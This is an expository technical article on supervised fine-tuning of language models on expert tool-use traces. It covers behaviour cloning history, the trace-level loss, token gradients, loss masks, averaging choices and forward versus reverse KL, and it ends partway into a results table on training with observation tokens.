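# Supervised fine-tuning of language models on expert action traces

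## Language models as policies and traces as demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning on expert action traces teaches a language model to carry out tasks that take several steps, such as searching the web or repairing a program. Someone first records the information available to an expert at each step, along with the expert's reasoning, its action and the result. The expert can be a person, a hand-written program or a stronger model. Training then makes the model more likely to write what the expert wrote in the same situation. Researchers in robotics and control call this behaviour cloning, and they were already applying it to vehicles by around 1990.

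### From next tokens to actions

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, the model computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product. If $x$ is the prompt and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ the text that follows it, then

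$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Pretraining sets those parameters by next-token prediction on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, already count this stage as behaviour cloning, which makes everyone who ever wrote a web page an expert of sorts.

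A language model can also write commands for a surrounding program (the harness) to run. For example, when the model writes a search command, the harness detects it, runs the search and pastes the results into the text before the model continues. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an action as a sequence of tokens that ends with a special end marker. In its setup, the model predicts each token from the history and the action's earlier tokens, and the environment executes the command only once it is complete. The model may therefore make dozens of predictions for each response from the environment.

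In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model inside a harness is a policy without any change to its architecture, because the product above gives the probability of every command it could write. Many agents write some reasoning before the command. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) treats this as two draws from the same model, first the reasoning and then an action that depends on the reasoning, the goal and the latest observation. The split matters little for imitation, so "action" can refer to both the reasoning and the command.

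### One trace, step by step

For example, Sheth and colleagues (2025) built a small dataset of traces in *SpatialTraceGen*. Their expert is GPT-4o, which receives an image, a question about it and three vision tools. A segmentation tool outlines the objects, a depth tool colours the image by distance from the camera, and a reconstruction tool renders the scene from above. One question is "What color is the largest shiny object?" Here is an outline of one of the traces for it.

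| Step | State: what the model can read | Action: what the model writes | Observation: what comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The image and the question | Reasoning, then a segmentation call | The image with its objects outlined |
| 1 | All of the above, plus the first call and the outlined image | Reasoning, then a depth call, because nearby objects look larger than they are | The image coloured by distance |
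| 2 | All of the above, plus the depth call and the depth image | Reasoning that the largest object is a brown cube, which isn't shiny; then the final answer, cyan | None; the attempt ends |

The whole table is the trace, also called a trajectory. In the notation of Huh and colleagues, the state at step $t$ is $s_t=(I,Q,H_t)$, where $I$ is the image, $Q$ the question and $H_t$ the list of earlier actions and observations. For imitation, each of the three rows becomes a training example that pairs a state with the action the expert took. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each action given its state.

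A reward is a number that scores what happened. Huh and colleagues attach one to every step, so their full trace is $(s_0,a_0,r_0,\dots,s_T,a_T,r_T)$. Most of the reward is a rating from a second GPT-4o prompt, the verifier, which grades each step out of ten. Their formula also has terms that penalise redundant tool calls and favour steps that advance the solution, but their experiments test only the verifier's part. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) instead uses a single reward between 0 and 1, which the environment gives when the attempt ends. Plain behaviour cloning does not use rewards, except perhaps to decide which traces to keep.

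In the second column of the table, and throughout, *state* means the history visible to the model. In most of reinforcement learning, it means the full condition of the environment, and a problem in which the agent has access to only part of that condition is a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP). Here the environment is a synthetic three-dimensional scene in which every object has a true size, position and material. The model never receives those values, only pixels and whatever the tools return. Its probabilities can depend only on this input, so if two different scenes produced the same image and the same tool outputs, the model would have to treat them identically. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* therefore uses one symbol for the context that the model can read and another for the environment's own state. Only the context enters the training loss.

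*SIRI* (2026) points out that the visible history generally does not contain everything relevant about the environment's true state. For example, according to *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026), a browser agent sees only the current page, not the site's layout or the most efficient route through it. A person who uses the site every day knows both, so their recorded clicks depend on knowledge missing from the recorded state, and the student model has to infer that knowledge.

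The designer chooses how much history to show the model. In the image example, the state grows. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) instead gave their web-browsing model a fresh written summary at every step, containing the question, the text of the current page and a few other items. The model's only memory of earlier steps was what the summary recorded. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for a console game on the last 32 frames, about three seconds of play. They note that a longer window captures the situation better but requires more computation.

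### Imitation or reinforcement, offline or online

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning can train the same model on the same tasks and still pull it in different directions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, write the two objectives in parallel form. Up to a constant factor they are

$$\max_\theta\sum_n\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\theta\sum_n\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[R(x_n,\hat y)\big].$$

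On the left, $y_n$ is the expert's fixed trace for task $x_n$. On the right, $\hat y$ is an attempt generated by the model, and $R$ is its reward. The dataset of Huh and colleagues illustrates the difference with a second trace for the same question, in which the expert asked for the view from above instead of the depth image and also answered cyan. A model that clones only the depth trace is not trained to choose the overhead view, whereas reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers would reward both traces equally.

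Imitation is easier to start with than reinforcement learning because every token of the expert's action is a target and nobody needs to write a scoring function. However, the model is trained only to match the expert. Nakano and colleagues argue that training on demonstrations alone does not directly optimise answer quality and is unlikely to lead far beyond human performance. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, but it depends on the model first producing good attempts by chance.

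Imitation and reinforcement learning can each be offline or online, depending on where the traces come from. Offline training works from a fixed file. Online training runs the current model in the environment and learns from what happens. Traces are *on-policy* when they come from the policy being trained. Plain behaviour cloning is offline, and most reinforcement learning for language models is online. However, offline reinforcement learning improves a policy from recorded traces with rewards, and imitation is online when a teacher takes over partway through the student's own attempts, as in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*. Offline data is convenient because nobody has to run the tools during training, but it doesn't include the results of calls the expert never made. For example, if the recorded step after the segmentation call is the depth call, the file doesn't show what a different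 call would have returned at that point.

### GRPO, pass@k and entropy

Reinforcement learning methods usually weight an attempt by its *advantage*, meaning how much better it turned out than some baseline for the same task. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict that baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of PPO, does without the critic. It samples a group of attempts at one task and compares them with each other:

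$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group. Say the model tries the shiny-object question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less so. As *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless tool call inside a successful attempt gains probability along with everything else. And if all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the group then contributes no gradient, apart from an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

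The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing $n\ge k$ attempts per problem, counting the $c$ that pass, and computing

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of $k$-sized subsets that contain no success. With 50 passes in 200 attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. The gap can be wide in practice: their code model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred. For a model about to enter reinforcement learning, pass@k at large $k$ is a rough measure of how many tasks will ever yield a success to learn from.

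Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If token $v$ has probability $p(v)$, the entropy is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. It is zero when one token has all the probability, about 0.69 when two tokens share it equally, and higher still when many tokens do. High entropy reduces accuracy somewhat on any single attempt but makes repeated attempts more varied. Chen and colleagues saw this trade-off when they changed the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. GRPO also depends on variety. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) observes that learning stagnates when the attempts in a group are too alike.

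### From driving to tool calls

The best-known early example of behaviour cloning is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Accounts of it often confuse two versions. The original, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in the late 1980s, learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, with no human driver involved. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported a later version that learned from a person's driving in under five minutes, with the camera image as the state and the person's steering direction as the label. But a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, and so never demonstrates how to get back there. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau addressed this by shifting each image sideways in software to make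 14 more and correcting the steering label for each. Long traces from language models have a version of the same problem, in which small errors build up.

Control researchers applied the idea to flight simulators. In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues turned logs of human flights into an autopilot. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the method in detail. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times, which produced about 90,000 recorded events, and a program induced decision trees that mapped the state of the aircraft to a control setting. The trees flew very smoothly because pruning had removed the pilots' stray corrections, but a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of the recordings.

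*WebGPT* applied this method to a large language model. Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI collected around 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions in a text-based browser, and fine-tuned GPT-3 with the people's commands as labels. They needed the demonstrations because a model trained only on ordinary text hasn't learned the format of valid browser commands. They then tried to improve on the cloned model. Human judges preferred the largest model after reinforcement learning to its purely cloned counterpart 58% of the time. When the researchers instead sampled 64 answers from the cloned model and kept the one that a learned reward model ranked highest, judges preferred it to the cloned model's usual answer 68% of the time, and to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

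That project's sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and then reinforcement learning has since become the usual one. Jelley and colleagues brought this sequence back to game-playing, where the benefit of supervised fine-tuning is easy to measure. Their agent had to run across an island to one of three launch pads. After training to imitate 9,875 hours of general human play, it reached a pad in 56% of attempts. Fine-tuning on just 300 successful traces raised this to 89%. They then used reinforcement learning to make the agent favour one particular pad.

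The middle step is not strictly necessary. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a model called R1-Zero acquired strong reasoning through reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. But its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning on "cold-start" data before reinforcement learning.

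## The loss: how likely the model finds the expert's actions

Behaviour cloning needs a single number to measure how far the model is from acting as the expert did. This is usually the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert's actions. The NLL is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Pretraining uses the same loss. Minimising it makes the recorded traces as probable as possible under the model.

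### The probability of a whole trace

Take a trace $\tau$ in which the expert, working on task $x$, took the actions $a_0,\dots,a_T$ in the states $s_0,\dots,s_T$ and got back the observations $o_0,\dots,o_{T-1}$. Now put the model in the expert's place. To reproduce this exact trace, the model would have to choose every one of those actions, and the environment would have to return every one of those observations. The probability of the trace is therefore a product:

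$$p_\theta(\tau)=\underbrace{p(x)}_{\text{task}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T}\underbrace{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{policy}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\underbrace{P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{environment}}.$$

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* has a slightly longer version, with one factor for how the environment's condition changes after an action and another for the response it returns. The model has no access to that condition, and the training file usually doesn't contain it. Summing over all the hidden conditions that could have produced a trace gives the single environment factor above. The sum leaves the policy factors unchanged because they depend only on the visible history.

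Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau)=\log p(x)+\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Only the middle sum contains the model's parameters $\theta$. For example, the depth tool returns the same coloured image for the same photograph whatever the model's weights are. The other terms are constants as far as training goes, and their gradient is zero. Adding up over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and flipping the sign leaves

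$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Huh and colleagues give this formula for fine-tuning on their image-tool traces. It weights every trace equally, whereas some offline reinforcement learning methods weight traces by reward.

Minimising the loss is maximum likelihood estimation for entire traces, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, a theoretical study of imitation learning. The loss therefore accounts for the order of events, even though each step enters the formula as a separate prediction problem. Computing the loss doesn't require knowing how the environment works or being able to run it.

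The environment terms drop out only because the model does not predict observations. Many observations are text, so the same network could learn to predict them too, and those terms would then depend on $\theta$.

### Down to single tokens

An action is itself a string of tokens, $a_t=(a_{t,1},\dots,a_{t,K_t})$, and the model's probability for it is the product of its next-token probabilities. So the loss for one step is

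$$-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K_t}\log\pi_\theta(a_{t,k}\mid s_t,a_{t,1},\dots,a_{t,k-1}).$$

The loss is the next-token loss from pretraining, computed only on the tokens the expert wrote. The marker that ends an action is one of those tokens, so the model also learns where to stop.

Here is the calculation for the last two steps of the shiny-object trace, with the reasoning left out and with invented tokens and probabilities.

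| Step | Expert's token | Model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth call | "call" | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Depth call | "depth" | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Depth call | end marker | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Final answer | "cyan" | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| Final answer | end marker | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The depth call has a loss of about 1.02 and the final answer about 0.56, for a total of 1.58, or a mean of 0.32 per token. The token "depth", which has a probability of 0.5, accounts for 44% of the total. Multiplying the probabilities before taking the log gives the same total. The model gives the depth call a probability of $0.9\times0.5\times0.8=0.36$ and the answer $0.6\times0.95=0.57$, so the probability of both is about 0.205, and $-\log 0.205\approx1.58$.

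Logarithms also keep the numbers within the range that computers can represent. A mean loss of 0.32 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.73. A trace with 6,000 such tokens would have a probability of around $10^{-825}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, but its total loss would be about 1,900.

### What the gradient does at one token

Before it produces probabilities, the network computes a score $z_v$ (a logit) for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The probabilities are $p_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the expert's token is $y$, the loss at this position is

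$$\ell=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_u e^{z_u},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbb{1}[v=y].$$

In words, the gradient is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with a one at the expert's token and zeros everywhere else, the *one-hot* target. Suppose that after "call" the model gives "depth" 0.5, "overhead" 0.3 and "segment" 0.2. The expert wrote "depth", so the gradient is $(-0.5,\,+0.3,\,+0.2)$. Gradient descent moves the other way, raising the score of "depth" and lowering the rest in proportion to the probability they had. If the scores moved by one full unit of this gradient, the probabilities would become roughly 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. (Real training changes the parameters, not the scores directly, and every context shares those parameters, so an update here also shifts predictions elsewhere.)

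This vector takes little compute to calculate because it needs no backward pass through the network. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sums the vector's squared length over the tokens of a trace and divides by the trace's loss to estimate how fast a student would learn from that trace.

The loss pushes the model toward the expert's token with strength $1-p_y$, which is 0.05 if the model already gave the token a probability of 0.95, but 0.99 if it gave the token 0.01. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, attribute both the effectiveness and the fragility of supervised fine-tuning to this property. An unlikely token may be what the model needs to learn, such as a tool call it would never have tried. It may also be a mistake, or one of several equally good wordings. The loss corrects the model equally strongly in all these cases, and if the model already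 had a sound alternative, the correction can overwrite useful knowledge.

Several methods therefore multiply each token's loss by a weight $w$. One of them, DFT, sets $w$ to $p_y$, the model's own probability for the expert's token. The pull then becomes $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is strongest at $p_y=0.5$ and almost vanishes at 0.01. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that for $w$ between 0 and 1, weighting a token's loss has the same gradient as replacing the one-hot target with a mix of that target (share $w$) and the model's current prediction (share $1-w$). With a low weight, the target is mostly the model's current prediction, so training changes that prediction little.

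That seems reasonable for synonyms but bad for a tool name that the student has never used. Li and colleagues also note that a weight of zero or more can shrink or enlarge the pull but can't reverse it. Their method keeps the standard loss, then rescales the change that fine-tuning made, reversing it in some places. On three models, it beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points in average mathematics scores, which is encouraging but only weak evidence of how it would do on long traces of tool use.

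### Teacher forcing

The context in each of these terms comes from the recording, a practice called *teacher forcing*. When the model predicts the token after "depth", the text before it contains "depth", even if the model gave "overhead" a higher probability. When it predicts the final answer, the state includes the depth image that the expert's call produced.

Teacher forcing computes the likelihood of an expert's sequence exactly, because that likelihood is the product of each token's probability given the expert's earlier tokens. It also makes training fast, since the model generates nothing and no tool has to run.

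But the training contexts differ from those the model will encounter when it acts alone. In the example, the model would write the expert's depth call only 36% of the time. The trace doesn't include the states that would follow the other 64% of the time, so a low loss on the trace is not evidence of what the model would do in those states.

### One pass per step, or one for the whole trace

Huh and colleagues create a separate training instance for each step. This approach is simple and always correct, but it repeats a lot of work. For example, the instance for the final answer contains all the text of the instance for the depth call, plus a bit more.

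The alternative is to run the whole trace through the model once, with a loss mask that limits the loss to the tokens the expert wrote. The other tokens serve only as context. This works because a standard language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so later parts of the trace can't affect earlier predictions. Goru, Mehta and Jain (2025) compare separate passes with a single pass in *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning*. For ordinary conversations, the total loss is identical, but computation grows with the cube of the number of turns for separate passes and with the square for a single pass.

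The difference comes from attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones and takes compute that grows with the square of the text's length. The synthetic search traces in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open model from NVIDIA, average 12 tool calls. For a trace of 12 equal steps, running a separate pass for each step takes $1^2+2^2+\dots+12^2=650$ units of attention compute, about 4.5 times the $12^2=144$ units for a single pass. For 50 steps, the ratio is about 17.

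A single pass requires each state to be the previous state with something added at the end. The harness in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* meets this requirement because it only appends. The browsing model of Nakano and colleagues received a newly written summary at every step, so its traces can't be processed in a single pass.

Models that reason before they answer are a more common exception. Many harnesses delete the reasoning from earlier turns, so a turn's reasoning is in the context while the model writes that turn's reply but not in later turns. Training on the full concatenated trace therefore conditions later steps on reasoning that will be missing when the model is used. To avoid this, Goru and colleagues put each reply into the sequence twice. One copy can attend to the reasoning and counts towards the loss, while the other can't attend to it and serves as context for later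 turns. They also renumber the token positions so that the distances between tokens match those in separate passes. This gives the correct total loss in one pass, but it makes the sequence longer and requires changes to the usual training code.

### How averaging changes what long traces weigh

The derived loss is a sum, but training code generally minimises an average. Dividing the whole sum by the total number of tokens only rescales it, whereas dividing each trace's loss by that trace's length changes the objective, because a token in a long trace then counts less than a token in a short one.

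A batch might contain a short trace with 2 steps of 100 expert-written tokens each and a long trace with 20 steps of 300 each.

| Average | Weight on one token | Short trace's share of the total weight | Weight of a token in the short trace, relative to one in the long trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token | 1 / (tokens in the batch) | 3% | 1 |
| Per step | 1 / (steps in the batch × tokens in this step) | 9% | 3 |
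| Per trace | 1 / (traces in the batch × tokens in this trace) | 50% | 30 |

Only the per-token average agrees with maximum likelihood. Yu and colleagues use the per-trace form, taking the mean loss within each trace before combining traces. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, calls the same two options for chat data token-averaged and conversation-averaged loss.

Per-token averaging can leave a batch with far less variety than its size suggests. *EviRover* (2026) makes this argument for reinforcement learning on agent traces, and the same arithmetic applies to supervised fine-tuning. If trace $i$ has a share $q_i$ of the weight, the effective number of traces is usually calculated as $1/\sum_i q_i^2$. In the example, this gives 1.07 for a batch of two traces.

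Whether steps or traces are weighted equally also affects the mix of tasks. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* discusses this effect for the problem of choosing the step at which a teacher should take over a student's attempt. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common, and attempts at one take 2 steps while attempts at the other take 100. If every step is equally likely to be chosen, 98% of the takeovers happen in the longer tasks, whereas the split is even if every attempt is equally likely to be chosen.

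The paper argues that anyone who thinks long tasks deserve the extra supervision should deliberately raise the share of long tasks rather than let trace length decide it. It also argues that a model learns less from a hundred steps of one trace than from a hundred steps of different traces, because steps from one trace share a task and much of their history.

That reply is sound for choosing takeover points, but giving each trace equal weight in the loss has a drawback. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), whose model fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, warns that per-sample averaging encourages brevity, presumably because tokens in short samples count for more. Its sample lengths vary by up to two orders of magnitude, so a per-token average would let the longest samples dominate. As a compromise, it divides each sample's summed loss by the square root of the token count, which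 would give the short trace in the example 15% of the weight. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) uses a square-averaging scheme for the same reason. *Nemotron 3 Super* averages over all tokens in a first stage of fine-tuning and per conversation in a second, to keep long outputs from dominating.

Sometimes the weighting is an accident of how software handles a batch that doesn't fit into memory, which it often has to split into mini-batches. For two samples with summed losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ and token counts $n_1$ and $n_2$, the per-token average is $(L_1+L_2)/(n_1+n_2)$. Software that averages within each mini-batch and then across mini-batches computes $\tfrac12(L_1/n_1+L_2/n_2)$ instead. With one trace per mini-batch, this is the per-trace average, even if the per-token average was intended. *Tulu 3* (2024) ran into this problem and switched to a plain sum, which weights all tokens equally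 and generally did better on its early data mixtures.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found the same error in three training frameworks (OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl). They measured its effect by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 46,000 worked solutions. Correcting the error raised the average benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, but the standard deviation between runs was nearly a point. Once they had fixed a much more harmful optimiser bug, the same correction raised the score from 53.4 to 54.0. The effect was therefore small for these solutions, which were at most 8,192 tokens long, but it could be larger for agent traces if their lengths are more uneven.

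### Forward KL divergence

So far the expert has been a file of fixed choices. But behind the file is a policy $\pi_e$, which might choose differently the next time it is in the same state. Averaged over the actions the expert could take in state $s$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_e(\cdot\mid s)}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=\underbrace{-\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\log\pi_e(a\mid s)}_{\text{entropy of the expert}}+\underbrace{\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_e\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}.$$

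Training can't change the expert's entropy, so minimising the expected loss minimises the second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from expert to student, averaged over the states in the data. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the expert's. This direction is usually called *forward* KL, and reverse KL swaps the two policies.

The entropy term sets the minimum expected loss. The dataset of Huh and colleagues has two traces for the shiny-object question, one with the depth image and one with the overhead view. If GPT-4o chose each tool half the time, the ideal probability for "depth" would be 0.5 and the minimum expected loss would be 0.69. The token with the highest loss in the table above could therefore already have the right probability. A training loss well below the minimum would mean the model was memorising individual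 traces.

An expert with several ways of acting isn't in itself a problem for a language model, though it can be for simpler policies. A controller that outputs a single steering angle, trained by squared error on a driver who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, learns to drive straight into the obstacle. If an expert uses two tools equally often, a language model can put half its probability on each and then continue with the one it picks, since every later token depends on the tool name it has already written.

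Some of the apparent variation may not be real, for example when a person's clicks depend on knowledge missing from the recorded state. The student can then do no better under this loss than match how often each click occurred.

Foster and colleagues work out what all this costs in data. For most of their results they assume that the student can represent the expert exactly. If the student is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, then after training on $n$ traces, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

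$$D_H^2\big(P_{\text{student}},P_{\text{expert}}\big)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 2 and measures how much the two distributions over whole traces differ. With a million candidates, 1,000 traces and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is about 0.034. The bound holds for both deterministic and stochastic experts.

Variation in the expert's actions does affect how quickly the student's reward catches up with the expert's. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the bound on the student's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of traces. If the expert varies, the bound generally shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many traces instead of twice as many. But the slower term depends on how much the expert's alternatives differ in value. If the depth image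 and the overhead view lead to the right answer equally often, choosing between them at random adds nothing to that term.

The assumption that the student can represent the expert is doubtful when a small model imitates a much larger one. The direction of the divergence then affects which errors the student makes. Forward KL is very large if the student gives almost no probability to an action the expert often takes, but it rises much less if the student gives extra probability to actions the expert rarely takes. Suppose the expert asks for the depth image 49% of the time and the overhead view 49% of the time, and pointlessly repeats the segmentation call in the remaining 2%. Suppose also that the student is too limited to match this distribution and can only learn one of two policies.

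| Policy | Depth | Overhead | Repeat | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Committed student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Supervised fine-tuning favours the spread-out student, although that student makes the pointless call a third of the time. The committed student almost never uses the overhead view, but it rarely does anything the expert would avoid, so reverse KL favours it.

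Supervised fine-tuning needs only the expert's text. Reverse KL, which might seem preferable for a student that will act alone, requires the expert's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Human experts can't supply these probabilities, and closed commercial models don't provide them. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares the two methods on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, using a teacher whose probabilities were available. Training with reverse KL on the student's own attempts took 9.9 GPU-hours and never reached the accuracy that supervised fine-tuning on brief teacher takeovers achieved in 0.67 GPU-hours. But the methods also differ in who writes the training text, so the gap may have little to do with the direction of the divergence.

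## Which tokens in a trace are trained on

The loss in the previous section counts only the tokens that the expert wrote. Training code enforces this with a *loss mask*, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each token in the trace:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{\sum_i m_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Here $y_1,y_2,\dots$ are all the tokens of the trace, including the prompt and the tool outputs, and $m_i$ is 1 if token $y_i$ counts toward the loss and 0 if it serves only as context. Leaving tool outputs out of the loss is a convention. The model already computes next-token probabilities at every position, so including tool outputs would take almost no extra compute, and several groups tried it in 2026.

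### How a loss mask works in practice

For the trace that uses the depth image to answer the shiny-object question, the mask looks like this.

| Part of the trace | Who wrote it | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, image and question | The harness and the user | 0 |
| Reasoning, segmentation call, end marker | The expert | 1 |
| Outlined image | The tool | 0 |
| Reasoning, depth call, end marker | The expert | 1 |
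| Depth image | The tool | 0 |
| Reasoning, final answer, end marker | The expert | 1 |

A zero removes a token as a target but keeps it as an input. When training raises the probability of the depth call, the gradient flows back through attention into the model's processing of the outlined image. The model therefore learns to use tool outputs without learning to predict them.

The list of targets usually starts as a copy of the input tokens, and the program replaces each token to be masked with −100, which the loss function skips. *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, warns that one standard data-preparation class does this only for padding, because it has no information about who wrote which token. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a popular training library, describes a setting that restricts the loss to the assistant's messages.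 This setting relies on markers in the chat template, the script that turns a conversation into one long text. Many models' original templates lack these markers.

Masks can also fail when the software shortens a long trace and cuts off the scored part, or when an image expands into many tokens and shifts the tokens after it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends building the mask segment by segment along with the trace. The program should then stop if the two differ in length or if the mask contains no ones. Neither check would catch a mask of the right length with its ones in the wrong places, so printing a trace with the scored tokens highlighted is also worthwhile.

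The same guide calls training on tool outputs "nonsense gradients dressed up as learning". This is correct for the reward-driven part of reinforcement learning, where a failed attempt's negative advantage would make the search engine's actual output less likely under the model. The guide applies the same criticism to supervised fine-tuning, where the argument is weaker. Raising the probability of a recorded observation fits the environment's factor in the probability of the trace, $P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$, which is reasonable to estimate, though whether doing so makes the model act better is an open question.

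Researchers first tested the convention on prompts. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when the training answers were short, giving prompt tokens a weight between 0.01 and 0.5 improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern across five models, and that a low-to-moderate prompt weight gave better starting points for later preference training. The gains can be small. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), training on the prompt as well as the answer raised the average from 38.7 to 39.4. There is more reason to expect that predicting observations would help an agent, because they result from actions, whereas a prompt comes before anything the model does.

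### Scoring the terminal's output as well

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested this on agents that work in a command-line terminal. Their objective, ActObs, is

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=\frac{L_{\text{act}}+\lambda L_{\text{obs}}}{N_{\text{act}}+\lambda N_{\text{obs}}},$$

where $L_{\text{act}}$ and $L_{\text{obs}}$ are the summed negative log-likelihoods of a trace's action tokens and observation tokens, and $N_{\text{act}}$ and $N_{\text{obs}}$ are the numbers of those tokens. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary fine-tuning on actions. The default, $\lambda=1$, weights every action and observation token equally, and prompts stay masked in both cases. The denominator keeps the loss on the same scale as $\lambda$ changes.

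They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 terminal traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They then trained each fine-tuned model with the same 135 steps of GRPO, with no loss on observations, on 2,392 other tasks that had automatic pass-or-fail checks. The main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

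| Model and stage | pass@1, actions only | pass@1, ActObs | pass@16, actions only | pass@16, ActObs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
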